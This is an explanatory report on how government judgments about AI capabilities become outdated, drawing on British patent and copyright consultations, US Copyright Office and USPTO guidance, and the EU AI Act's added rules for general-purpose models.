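# How governments' judgments about AI capabilities go out of date, and what can be done about it

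## What is a capability assumption, and how does it enter a rule?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the set of laws, regulations and official guidance that governments use to try to benefit from AI and limit its harms. To write it, officials must judge what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving, and how to measure their abilities. They usually make these judgments early, often years before a rule applies, and the rule may then stay in force for a decade or more. AI has changed a great deal in less time than that. In Britain, the European Union (EU) and the United States, governments have relied on judgments about AI that became outdated, in some cases before the rule had taken effect.

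A *capability assumption* is a judgment about AI that a policy relies on. It concerns what AI can do, what it will do, or how to measure its abilities. A minister may state one openly by telling Parliament that no machine can yet do a certain job. Others are implied by a definition, a cost estimate or a start date, and these are harder to catch because nobody thinks to challenge an assumption that was never argued for.

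### Five kinds of assumption

The simplest kind of capability assumption is a *limit*, which says that AI cannot do a particular task. For example, a justice ministry might leave court interpreters out of a retraining scheme because it assumes AI cannot interpret live testimony. A single AI system that can do this would be enough to refute the assumption.

A *pace* assumption is a judgment about how quickly AI capabilities will change. A transport ministry might plan its driver training on the view that lorries will not drive themselves for decades. Many assumptions about AI's limits also contain an unstated pace assumption. "AI cannot interpret testimony" may be true when legislators draft a law, but if they rely on it in a law that should last ten years, the law works only if the limit also lasts ten years.

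With a *proxy*, officials measure something easy in place of ability, which is hard to measure. A regulator might order safety tests for every AI model whose developer used more than a certain amount of computing to train it, on the view that computing power tracks ability. The unit here is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total as

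training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A legal line at some such total is a *compute threshold*. The count can stay accurate for ever while its connection with ability weakens.

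An assumption about *form* concerns what sort of thing AI is. A legislature that thinks of AI as a product with one use might place duties on sellers of "recruitment software". Employers might then start sorting applicants with a chatbot that nobody sold for recruitment. Such a chatbot runs on a *general-purpose AI model*, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so a model can stop being one when better models appear, even if it hasn't changed.

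The last kind of assumption is about *uptake*. A finance ministry might estimate the cost of a licensing scheme by assuming that one accountancy firm in ten will adopt AI within five years. Adoption depends on price, trust and law as well as on what AI can do, so officials can misjudge uptake even when they understand the technology.

### From evidence to application

A rule goes through broadly similar stages in the three jurisdictions, although the names differ and the checks fall in different places.

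| Stage | Britain | EU | United States (federal agencies) | Assumptions that tend to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Call for evidence | Call for evidence | Request for information, or advance notice of a rule | Limit, pace |
| Consultation | Views on one or more options | Public consultation before the Commission's proposal | Public comment on a draft rule | Limit, form |
| Impact assessment | Options assessment, then final assessment | Assessment alongside the proposal | Regulatory impact analysis for the costliest rules | Uptake, pace |
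| Legislation | Act of Parliament, often with later regulations by ministers | Parliament and Council amend and adopt | Final rule under an existing statute | Form, proxy |
| Entry into force | Date in the law, or a minister's order | Usually 20 days after publication | Usually at least 30 days after publication | Pace |
| Application | Same date or later | Often months or years later | Compliance date in the rule | Pace |

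In Britain, the government issues a call for evidence to learn what people know about a topic, and a consultation to get views on what it might do. The official guidance *Calls for evidence* warns that departments may face legal consequences if they publish a call for evidence when they are really consulting. Assumptions about the limits of AI often enter at this stage through the wording of the questions. For example, when the British government consulted on patents for inventions devised by AI, it had to take a view on whether AI could yet invent.

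The next step is a written assessment. Under the UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), a department that expects its measure to cost or save businesses more than £10 million a year must normally write an options assessment before it announces regulation as its preferred choice. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent advisory body, rates the assessment green or red. After a red rating, the department can still ask ministers to agree to the measure, as long as it discloses the committee's concerns. For measures other than bills, an assumption that few firms will use a kind of AI can keep the estimated cost of regulating it below £10 million. The measure can then avoid both the full assessment and review by the committee, which might have questioned the assumption.

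The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which assesses four options for the use of copyright works in AI training, shows how much can depend on such a number. Officials started from the £12 billion that the British AI sector added to the economy in 2024 and assumed that it would grow by 10 to 40 per cent a year, as earlier general-purpose technologies had. Over six years, the low rate gives 12 × 1.1⁶, or about £21 billion, and the high rate gives 12 × 1.4⁶, or about £90 billion, which matches the published range of £20–90 billion for 2030. Yet they also recorded that the sector's output had more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, which is far above the top of their range. One year of fast growth does not refute a six-year projection, but it shows that the range came from the history of other technologies. The officials stated this assumption openly, and warned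 that new training methods, such as the use of synthetic data, could change how much copyright material matters to developers. They put no monetary values on the four options and left a full assessment until any legislation.

That final assessment goes to Parliament with the legislation. When an Act leaves the details to later regulations by ministers, the UK government tells departments to revise the earlier assessment if new information has changed its assumptions. This is a useful second check, but the duty does not extend to commencement orders, which ministers use to bring Acts into force. A department can therefore bring an Act into force several years after Parliament passed it without reassessing what AI can do.

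After that, the next routine check is the post-implementation review, which many regulations require within five years of their start. It could catch an outdated capability assumption, because under UK government guidance reviewers look for effects that the original assessment missed, including those caused by changes in the outside world. But reviews run late. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), departments cut the number of overdue reviews from more than 80 in April 2025 to 47 that December, but it was still 47 in May 2026. Four belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy. The earlier checks run late too. The committee's chair, Gibson (2025), complained in *Too many Impact Assessments are submitted late* that legislation was still reaching Parliament without committee opinions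 that should have been available. If a department gathers evidence in 2026, makes regulations in 2028 and starts them in 2029, even a punctual review in 2034 would be examining a judgment eight years old.

The EU's weak point comes earlier, when legislators amend a proposed law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes an impact assessment with its proposal, and an internal board examines the assessment's quality. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then amend the text, often for more than a year. Both have agreed to assess their own substantial amendments where they think it appropriate, but they seldom do. The assessment may therefore not match the final law. For example, legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft. The long wait between a law's entry into force and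 its application gives firms time to prepare, but it also rests on a pace assumption, that the duties will still fit the technology when they begin.

In the United States, Congress can pass a statute without an assessment of this kind. The Congressional Budget Office mainly estimates a bill's effect on the federal budget. Agencies that make rules under a statute publish a draft and take comments, and for the costliest rules they also write an impact analysis that a White House office reviews. Courts then require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the draft. An agency that learns halfway through that AI capabilities have changed may have to rewrite the draft and take comments again, which is a reason to keep the old assumption. A president can avoid these steps by issuing an executive order, which requires neither public comment nor an impact analysis. Little review is required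 once a rule is in place. The main general duty to review applies to rules with a significant economic effect on many small businesses or other small bodies, and it allows ten years.

The impact assessment is thus the last systematic check on limits, pace and uptake. Proxies and forms often get no systematic check, because economists take the rule's definitions and thresholds as given when they estimate its costs. The last check on those depends on how closely legislators or agency lawyers read the wording.

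### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is hard to time decisions about regulating a technology. While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today anyone can see the harm, but change is hard because so many other things depend on the car as it is.

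Collingridge thought better forecasting would never solve this, and advised preferring *corrigible* decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some forecast of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy's solution is to treat prediction as a matter of degree. The electric car was new in 1990, but its consequences were far easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908.

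The objection is a strong one for AI rules, because frequent reviews take up officials' time and leave firms unsure what the law will require. Whether the reviews are worth it depends on how often capability assumptions fail. Genus and Stirling point to a partial answer from Collingridge himself, who held that knowledge of similar decisions can help prevent large mistakes even when nobody knows much about the technology. A record of past judgments about AI provides that kind of knowledge.

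Collingridge was writing about a technology's effects, whereas a capability assumption is about what the technology can do, which comes before its effects. The distinction matters more for AI than it did for the car, because an AI system's abilities can keep changing after millions of people have come to depend on it. A regulator may therefore face the ignorance of the early stage and the entrenchment of the late one at the same time.

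The *pacing problem* is the simpler complaint that technology changes faster than law. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book about this problem. In his chapter, Marchant argues that fields such as computing and DNA sequencing had sped up while legislatures, agencies and courts had slowed down. Andrew Askland writes in the introduction that regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology that is already moving away from lawyers' description of it. Marchant's most telling example is an air pollution statute that kept an old number after the science had changed. Congress tied some legal duties to a particular ozone standard, and the mismatch was foreseeable from the text alone because the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically.

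Askland also considers the opposite view, that lawyers should ignore a technology until it has real effects. The reply is that lawyers who follow a technology from early on will understand it better when they need to, and that waiting risks lock-in, the point at which other systems depend on a design and it is hard to change. Collingridge worried about lock-in too, but his dilemma and the pacing problem can arise separately. A government that could legislate overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what rules to write. If it had perfect foresight but took five years to pass a law, it would face only the pacing problem, and could get round it by starting early.

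### Three tests

Even when a judgment about AI fails to match events, the policy built on it may not have been a mistake. Suppose that courts begin to use AI interpreters three years after the justice ministry in the earlier example left interpreters out of its retraining scheme.

A judgment about AI capabilities may be false when made or become false later. If a published trial had already shown an AI system interpreting testimony well, the ministry was wrong from the start and should have gathered better evidence. If the first such system appeared two years afterwards, the judgment was right when made, and more diligent research might have made no difference, although an early review could have. To tell these cases apart, one needs a dated record of what AI systems could do and a close reading of the original wording, since "AI cannot yet interpret testimony" is a claim only about the time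 of writing.

Officials may mention an AI capability but base their decision on something else, such as the fact that interpreters already had their own training fund. Government responses and impact assessments usually give the reasons for a decision, which helps show whether it depended on the capability assumption, though the published reasons are not always the real ones.

*Would a correct judgment have changed the outcome?* A ministry can sincerely rely on a judgment and still have a second reason that would have led to the same decision by itself. If the finance ministry had already refused to pay for more places, the interpreters would have got nothing even with a perfect forecast. Nobody can rerun the decision, so the answer is usually a matter of degree. The best clues are what the same ministry did once it knew better and what other governments chose when they started from a different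 view of AI.

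## What became of the British view that AI could not yet invent?

A patent gives its owner control of an invention for up to 20 years in exchange for making it public. British law requires applicants to name a human inventor, because ownership starts with that person. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, challenged this rule by applying for patents on a food container and a light beacon that he said his AI system, DABUS, had devised by itself. The Intellectual Property Office, which grants British patents, turned him down, but its hearing officer called for a debate on whether patent law was still fit for purpose, as the UK Government noted in a 2020 call for views. Thaler lost again in the High Court, the Court of Appeal and, in December 2023, the Supreme Court, as ITPro reported in *Supreme Court ruling on AI patents could hinder UK's future AI ambitions*. None of these courts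 had to decide whether DABUS had invented anything.

Parliament could change the rule, and for a time the government seemed willing to ask it to. In March 2021 the UK Government reported that many respondents to its call for views thought the rule might hold back innovation as the use of AI grew. The trade magazine Managing IP wrote in *First thoughts* that the Office was ready to consider legislation that would reverse Thaler's defeat. In June 2022 ministers decided to leave the law unchanged, giving as one reason that AI could not yet invent.

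### The consultation and the response

From 29 October 2021 to 7 January 2022, the government consulted on patents and on two questions about copyright. One concerned *computer-generated works*, such as a picture or a text with no human author. The other concerned *text and data mining*, in which software copies and analyses large numbers of works to find patterns. Its uses include training AI.

| Question | Written responses with a view | Options besides no change | Decision in June 2022 |
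|---|---|---|---|
| Patents for inventions devised by AI | 48 | Treat the person who arranged for the AI to invent as the inventor; let applicants name an AI, or nobody; create a new and weaker right | No change |
| Copyright in computer-generated works | 61 | Remove it; replace it with a narrower or shorter right, lasting perhaps five years | No change |
| Text and data mining | 65 | Improve licensing; allow mining for commercial research; allow it for any purpose, with or without an opt-out for copyright owners | Allow it for any purpose, with no opt-out |

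The options come from the UK Government's consultation paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, and the decisions from its response of 28 June 2022, which has the same title.

The government received 88 written submissions and held six round tables. In its summary it reported that most respondents thought AI "not yet advanced enough to invent without human intervention". Officials were more cautious in the fuller account, where they attributed that opinion to respondents from the technology sector and wrote that "many" respondents thought AI could not invent without *significant* human intervention. An AI system that needs a one-line request might well invent without significant human intervention, even though it needs some. The government offered no test of its own, so its view of what AI could do rested on the opinions of a few dozen organisations and individuals, many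 with a stake in the answer.

When discussing computer-generated works, ministers also called the use of AI "still in its early stages". This was a judgment about how widely AI was used rather than what it could do, though people could easily take it as a comment on invention.

The British government promised to keep both areas of law under review but set no date for either review. For patents, it would monitor how people used AI in research and press for international agreement on inventorship. For computer-generated works, it would follow court cases, talk to interested groups and foreign governments, and welcome new evidence.

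### How much the patent decision depended on AI's abilities

Apart from the view that AI could not yet invent, the main reason to wait was to keep British patent law consistent with other countries' laws. The Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation stage impact assessment on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2021) records that the five territories receiving 80 per cent of the world's patent applications all required a human inventor. A firm that named an AI system as the inventor on its British patent might therefore fail to patent the same invention in America or the rest of Europe. Most respondents said that any change had to be harmonised across countries. A government convinced in 2022 that AI could invent would still have had this reason to wait.

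However, the harmonisation argument is weaker against some options than others. Under the first alternative in the table, applicants would still have named a human, the person who had arranged for the AI to do the inventing. The UK Government wrote in its consultation paper that this would not harm applications abroad. That was perhaps too optimistic, since a foreign court could still find that the named person had invented nothing. But since the Government had taken this view, harmonisation alone cannot explain why ministers rejected the option. Some respondents objected that naming a human was disingenuous when AI was the sole deviser, and respondents could not agree on who should own the patent.

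Here the assumption that AI could not yet invent probably did influence the decision. If AI cannot invent, there is no point in deciding who should get credit for its inventions. Many respondents also told the government that AI inventions should become patentable once AI could make them. A better forecast might therefore have won more support for the first option, though ministers would have had to settle who would own the inventions before they could legislate. A better forecast would hardly have persuaded ministers to let applicants name an AI as the inventor.

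### Computer-generated works

The copyright decision stood for a much shorter time. Parliament created the protection for computer-generated works in an Act of 1988. The protection lasts 50 years and belongs to the person who made the arrangements for the work. Most countries have nothing like it. While the bill was going through Parliament, Lord Young, the trade secretary, said he wanted people to invest in AI "with confidence".

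"Early stages" was a reasonable description in June 2022. According to the Intellectual Property Office, only 4 per cent of British firms had used AI in 2020, and there was no evidence that computer-generated works were putting human creators under serious competitive pressure. Yet the Office's analysts wrote that people could already find computer-generated images indistinguishable from those made by humans. Officials had noticed the ability and were waiting for people to use it. The image generator Stable Diffusion became freely available that August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

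The UK government reversed its position in March 2026. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes removing the protection for works made wholly by AI while keeping ordinary copyright for works that people make with AI's help. Officials reasoned that such works were difficult and costly to produce in the 1980s, but AI could now produce them in large quantities at very low cost, so nobody needed a reward for making them. Of the online respondents who answered the question, 78 per cent opposed keeping the protection. OpenAI said that removal would not affect it because it claimed no copyright in what its models produced.

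Better AI does not fully explain why the government changed its mind, because the argument that computer-generated works are cheap to make was not new. Respondents had made it before the 2021 consultation, and the Intellectual Property Office had observed that America had no shortage of such works despite giving them no protection. The burden of proof had also changed. Ministers kept the protection in 2022 because nobody had shown that it did harm, then proposed removing it in 2026 because nobody had shown that it did good. On both occasions there was very little evidence that anyone relied on it.

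### The exception for text and data mining

Since 2014, British law has let researchers copy works for non-commercial text and data mining without the owner's permission. The 2022 plan would have extended this to everyone, including companies training AI for profit. Copyright owners could still have charged for access to their works, but they could not have charged extra for mining, and they could not have opted out. Ministers wanted Britain to compete for AI developers with places such as Japan and Singapore, which already had broad exceptions.

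The officials behind this plan mostly pictured mining as a kind of research. That assumption went out of date faster than the view that AI could not yet invent. The Intellectual Property Office gave the example of searching academic papers for molecular pathways common to Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. To indicate what copyright owners might lose, it cited a publishers' forecast that the European market for mining licences would be worth more than €56 million by 2019. Mining of this kind produces findings, which do not compete with the papers they come from, whereas a generative model trained on novels can produce more novels. By 2026 the UK Government was writing that the outputs of such models "may compete with the very creators they learn from".

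Some respondents already feared in 2022 that synthetic voices would replace audiobook narrators, and the government answered that the effects on performers "remain unclear".

In February 2023 a minister told MPs that the government would not go ahead with the exception, and talks on a voluntary code between AI companies and copyright owners collapsed a year later. Generative AI had made the plan much harder to defend, but it was not the only reason the government dropped it. Copyright owners had opposed the exception from the start because it would cost them licence fees, and they would have objected even without generative AI.

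A new government tried again with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It offered four options: no change, stronger copyright, a broad exception, and an exception from which copyright owners could opt out. Ministers preferred the last. They received 11,520 responses, about 130 times as many as in 2022. In *GenAI & IP*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that only 3 per cent of those who answered online supported the government's preference. Many people had sent in template answers from campaigns, so the percentage is a poor measure of national opinion. Still, the plan had little support anywhere. Creators thought an opt-out would be impractical, while some in the AI sector thought Britain would remain stricter than its competitors.

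In March 2026 the government dropped its preferred option without choosing another. It promised more research, and a consultation that summer on *digital replicas*, AI imitations of a person's face or voice. By October it had not begun the consultation. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, asked in a letter (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026) when it would start and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

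### An impact assessment without a total

Parliament had required the government to assess the economic effects of all four options. In the resulting 2026 impact assessment, discussed earlier, the government gave no monetary values for the options and did not choose a preferred one, explaining that the evidence and the international situation were changing rapidly.

Economists value a policy by comparing the world with it to the world without it. Here officials could not say what the world without it would look like, so they described two possibilities. In one, AI companies keep training their models in permissive countries and pay for few of the works that are publicly available online. In the other, foreign court rulings or better blocking tools lead companies to buy more licences. A broad British exception would cost creators relatively little in the first case, because companies already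 avoid paying by training abroad, and more in the second, because it would undercut a growing market. For an exception with an opt-out, officials could not tell whether creators' income would rise or fall, since that depended on how many creators opted out and whether developers respected the opt-outs.

The Intellectual Property Office had already lacked the data to quantify any option in 2021. It had hoped that the consultation would fill the gaps, but respondents supplied almost no numbers about licensing. After more than four years, officials could describe the uncertainty better, but they still could not calculate the effect of changing the law.

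They did publish figures for the economy as a whole. The projection that the AI sector would grow by 10 to 40 per cent a year drew on a range of earlier technologies, from railways at 8 per cent to mobile telecoms at 40 per cent. In the same footnote, officials recorded that the British AI sector had actually grown by 79 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024. Nobody should extend that rate to 2030, as it would give

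£11.8 billion × 1.79⁶ ≈ £390 billion,

or roughly 15 per cent of the present British economy. But growth need not stay so high for long to break the forecast. Two more years at 79 per cent, followed by four at 40 per cent, would give about £145 billion, well above the published maximum of £90 billion. The analogy with railways and telephones contains a pace assumption, that AI will spread no faster than the fastest of its predecessors, and the only measurements of AI itself pointed the other way.

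Officials took a second estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. It suggests that using AI across the economy could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to British productivity growth. Officials converted this into £55–140 billion in 2030, a figure they called highly uncertain. The gain also depends on uptake, which was growing quickly. The share of British businesses using AI rose from 16 to 25 per cent between January and December 2025.

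These forecasts measure how much AI might be worth to Britain, but the decision depended on how much of that value copyright law would add or take away. Even perfect forecasts would therefore not have shown ministers which option to choose. The best clue in the assessment is that only about 1 per cent of businesses said legal risks over copyright were preventing or delaying their use of AI. This suggests a small effect on adoption, though we can learn little from it about companies that might have trained models in Britain and went elsewhere.

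### What would reopen the question in America?

American officials faced the same two problems, and the US Copyright Office was more precise about what might change its conclusion. In January 2025 it published the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that a person who only types prompts is not the author of the output, because prompts do not give enough control over the details of the work. The Office based this on the technology then generally available, and wrote that it might have to reach a different conclusion if later systems gave users enough control over those details. People can already get copyright protection for what they add themselves. According to the UK Government, the Office has registered hundreds of works containing AI material, including works whose authors arranged or modified that material creatively enough.

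The Copyright Office had in mind technical changes that give humans greater control. An AI system that wrote a fine novel from a one-line request would be far more capable than those of 2025, but its user would have no better claim to be the author.

The US Patent and Trademark Office has changed its guidance without pointing to any such development. In 2024 it told examiners to judge inventions made with AI by a test that courts use for joint inventors, under which each person must have made a significant enough contribution. It dropped that approach in November 2025. As the law firm Keltie explains in *USPTO publishes new guidance on inventorship for AI-assisted inventions* (2026), the agency now holds that the test does not apply between a human and an AI system. Both versions start from the rule that only people can be inventors. Progress in AI cannot change that rule by itself, although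 it can leave more inventions without anyone who qualifies. The US decision to keep the rule also supports the view that Britain would have kept requiring human inventors whatever it had believed about AI in 2022.

The British ministers' approach fell somewhere between those of the two American agencies. They identified inventing without human intervention as the ability that mattered, but they did not specify any event or measurement that would show AI had acquired it and so start a review.

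### Proteins and proofs

Evidence on that ability was much better by late 2026. In November OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models usually do this job, and here they still helped to supply the protein sequences and choose the candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of attaching to five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs worked, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

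Whether this counts as invention by AI depends on what the people did. In its 2021 glossary, the Intellectual Property Office called an invention *AI-assisted* if a human devised it using AI as a tool, and *AI-devised* if the AI was the inventor. It admitted that many cases would fall between the two. British courts look for the person who came up with the inventive idea. Someone who asks for a protein that sticks to a particular target sets a problem for whoever finds the protein to solve. Help from specialised models does not make a human the inventor either, since those models are AI systems too. OpenAI's scientists may qualify as inventors if they guided the designs closely, but if they mainly set the targets and tested the results, the proteins look AI-devised.

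OpenAI's results are therefore strong evidence against the looser opinion of 2022, that AI could not invent without significant human intervention. They do not refute the strict opinion, because people still started the project. But no system that works at someone's request could ever refute it, which makes it a poor guide for policy. Even a protein that binds could be patented only if it were new, not obvious to specialists, and useful in some industry.

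Mathematics offers a purer example of original work. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. An internal model found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Almost all the respondents of 2022 had described AI as a tool used by human inventors, which is hard to reconcile with a model finding such a proof. Yet nobody could patent the result, because British law does not count a mathematical method as an invention. The proof shows that AI can have an original idea, which is only part of what patent law requires.

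The view that AI could not invent was defensible in 2022 but, in the form that mattered for policy, out of date by the end of 2026. The practical effect may be hard to see at first, because a company can name the scientist who ran the model as the inventor, and the patent may stand until a competitor disputes it. The Intellectual Property Office warned in 2021 that people might challenge patents by arguing that the applicant had named the wrong human. If AI does more of the inventing, more patents will be open to that challenge.

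## What did the EU's AI Act assume in 2021, and what had to change?

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, officials assumed that the maker of an AI system can state its purpose in advance, and that the danger depends mostly on that purpose. They proposed to ban a few uses, place strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and leave most others alone. Legislators kept this design, but before the Act became law in 2024 they had to add a second set of rules for models that have no particular purpose. The Commission had misjudged what form AI would take, whereas the British view that AI could not yet invent concerned a limit on what AI could do.

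### What the Commission expected

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) called AI an "emerging general-purpose technology", meaning that its techniques could be applied in almost any field, not that a single model could do many different jobs. A footnote said that "the majority of AI systems are rule-based", which means they follow instructions written by programmers. The sections on the state of the technology and the problems to be solved did not discuss language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then write and answer questions. The closest mention was in a passage about the European market, which said that "advanced models work with billions of parameters" and concluded that companies would have to scale up to compete. Lee and Chaudhry call the proposal itself "conspicuously devoid of references to general-purpose AI" in *Obligations for general-purpose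 AI models*.

Officials knew that AI could produce text and pictures. They widened an OECD definition of AI to cover outputs such as deep fakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people), and they wanted companies to tell users when they were talking to a chatbot. They also rejected any definition tied to one technique, because it would "quickly become outdated". This was good judgement, since ChatGPT fits the broad definition they chose. The problem came next, when the law had to sort systems by use.

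The European Commission expected AI to spread quickly. It cited a survey in which 42 per cent of European firms already used at least one kind of AI and another 18 per cent planned to start within two years. But it expected the law to burden only a small part of this activity. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk, and that meeting the new requirements would cost €100–500 million by 2025. Kutterer (2024) writes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI* that the high-risk percentage was meant to counter the criticism that the Commission was overregulating a young market.

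The cost depended directly on that percentage. Officials put it at up to 4–5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, and they cited forecasts that the EU's AI market would be worth €32–66 billion in 2025. Multiplying the lowest figures for the market and the high-risk share, and then the highest, gives nearly the published range:

€32 billion × 5% × 5% = €80 million

€66 billion × 15% × 5% = €495 million

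If twice as many applications had turned out to be high-risk, the cost would have doubled too.

Officials calculated these costs per application. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much time companies would spend on each new task, calculated the cost for one AI product, and scaled this up to the whole market. The Commission's own table, in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), puts the requirements at €6,000–7,000 per application, with €5,000–8,000 in recurring costs and €3,000–7,500 for verifying compliance. The table has no entry for a model on which other companies build thousands of applications.

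The Commission's internal review body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the first draft a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. Its members wanted to know how officials could reliably identify high risks when AI systems are complex, keep changing and behave unpredictably. They also asked how a changing list of high-risk uses would give companies legal certainty. They approved a revised version in March 2021, but said officials had still not clearly justified their cost figures and should explain why these differed from the supporting study's. They did not ask in either opinion what would happen if a system had no particular use.

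### One model, thousands of uses

Under the Commission's draft, a company would first state what its AI system was for. If the Act listed that use as high-risk, the company would have to meet requirements on training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before it could sell the system. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023) traced this structure to EU product law, in which a product has one well-defined purpose. A lift, for example, carries people between floors, and an inspector can test whether it does so safely.

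Until recently, most AI fitted this pattern. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that developers of earlier machine-learning systems needed new labelled data and a new model for every task. Some models were so specialised that one could detect brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but do much worse on similar scans from another. Developers train a *foundation model* on an enormous range of data and can then adapt it to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021, the year of the Commission's proposal.

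Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, and its customers use it to filter spam, draft letters and screen job applicants. Legislators could treat the model as high-risk because of the last use. The developer would then have to show that the model was accurate and fair for every high-risk use a customer might think of, and an email company would help pay for tests unrelated to spam. Alternatively, legislators could wait until the model was put to a specific use, and place the duties on the recruitment firm using it to screen applicants. But that firm cannot inspect the training data, and may be unable to correct the faults it finds.

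In 2021 the Commission recognised a similar problem one step further along the supply chain. It argued that existing laws on fundamental rights put most of the burden on the organisations that use AI, although the companies that supply it might be better able to prevent harm early. The recruitment firm in the example supplies an AI system to employers, but it depends on the model's developer much as the employers depend on the firm.

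Some risks also pass from a model to everything companies build on it. Bruegel gives the example of GPT-4. Its developer, OpenAI, knew that the training data favoured English because more than 60 per cent of websites are in that language. If a thousand firms build products on the model, all of them may inherit the bias, and no single firm can see how far it has spread. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared trying to bring such systems under the Act to fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

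### How legislators repaired the draft

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) traces the rules on general-purpose AI through the Council and Parliament, which each adopted a position before negotiating a common text. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that helped shape those rules, so Uuk has a stake in how people tell the story.

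| Date | Step | What it meant for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| August 2021 | Public feedback | The Future of Life Institute and others warn of a gap |
| November 2021 | Text from Slovenia, then chairing the Council | First suggestion of separate treatment |
| 2022 | Work under France's chairmanship | Proposal to treat it independently of other AI |
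| December 2022 | Council's position | Some duties for providers |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Specific duties for developers of foundation models |
| December 2023 | Political deal | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, and stricter ones for the most capable |
| August 2025 | Duties begin | The Commission cannot yet enforce them |
| August 2026 | Enforcement begins | The Commission can impose fines and order changes |

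Slovenia first gave general-purpose AI its own article, mainly to say that the Act would not apply to it until someone put it to a regulated use. The Council went further in December 2022, when national governments agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have certain obligations even though other companies would decide how to use those systems.

Parliament wanted developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, test their models, and write instructions that other companies could use. Bruegel welcomed these duties but objected that applying them in full to small and large developers alike might strengthen the few firms already in the lead. It suggested lighter duties for models without systemic importance. According to Gstrein and colleagues, France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that challenged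 Parliament's approach, and negotiators reached a deal only after a 36-hour session.

The final Act resembles Bruegel's suggestion. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of free and open-source models need only do the last two. If a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, its provider must also evaluate it, test how it responds to deliberate attacks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft or tampering. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it.

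Negotiators tried not to repeat the mistake of 2021. The *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft from the last stage of the talks, defined "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also proposed letting the Commission update technical parts of the definition of a general-purpose model, because the technology was moving fast. The European Commission now links systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or others with an equivalent impact. The set of models covered can therefore change as the technology advances, whereas a fixed description of the best models of 2023 would already be out of date.

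The Commission could not enforce the revised rules until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the original proposal. From that date it could demand information, evaluate models, order changes and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Did ChatGPT expose an obsolete draft?

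Many people say that systems like ChatGPT caught EU legislators by surprise. Bruegel wrote in July 2023 that the draft might have seemed right for the technology of 2021 but "did not anticipate" ChatGPT. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of such systems "surprised" EU legislators in 2023. Lee and Chaudhry are more forgiving, and point out that few people other than AI experts had heard of general-purpose AI when the Commission published its proposal.

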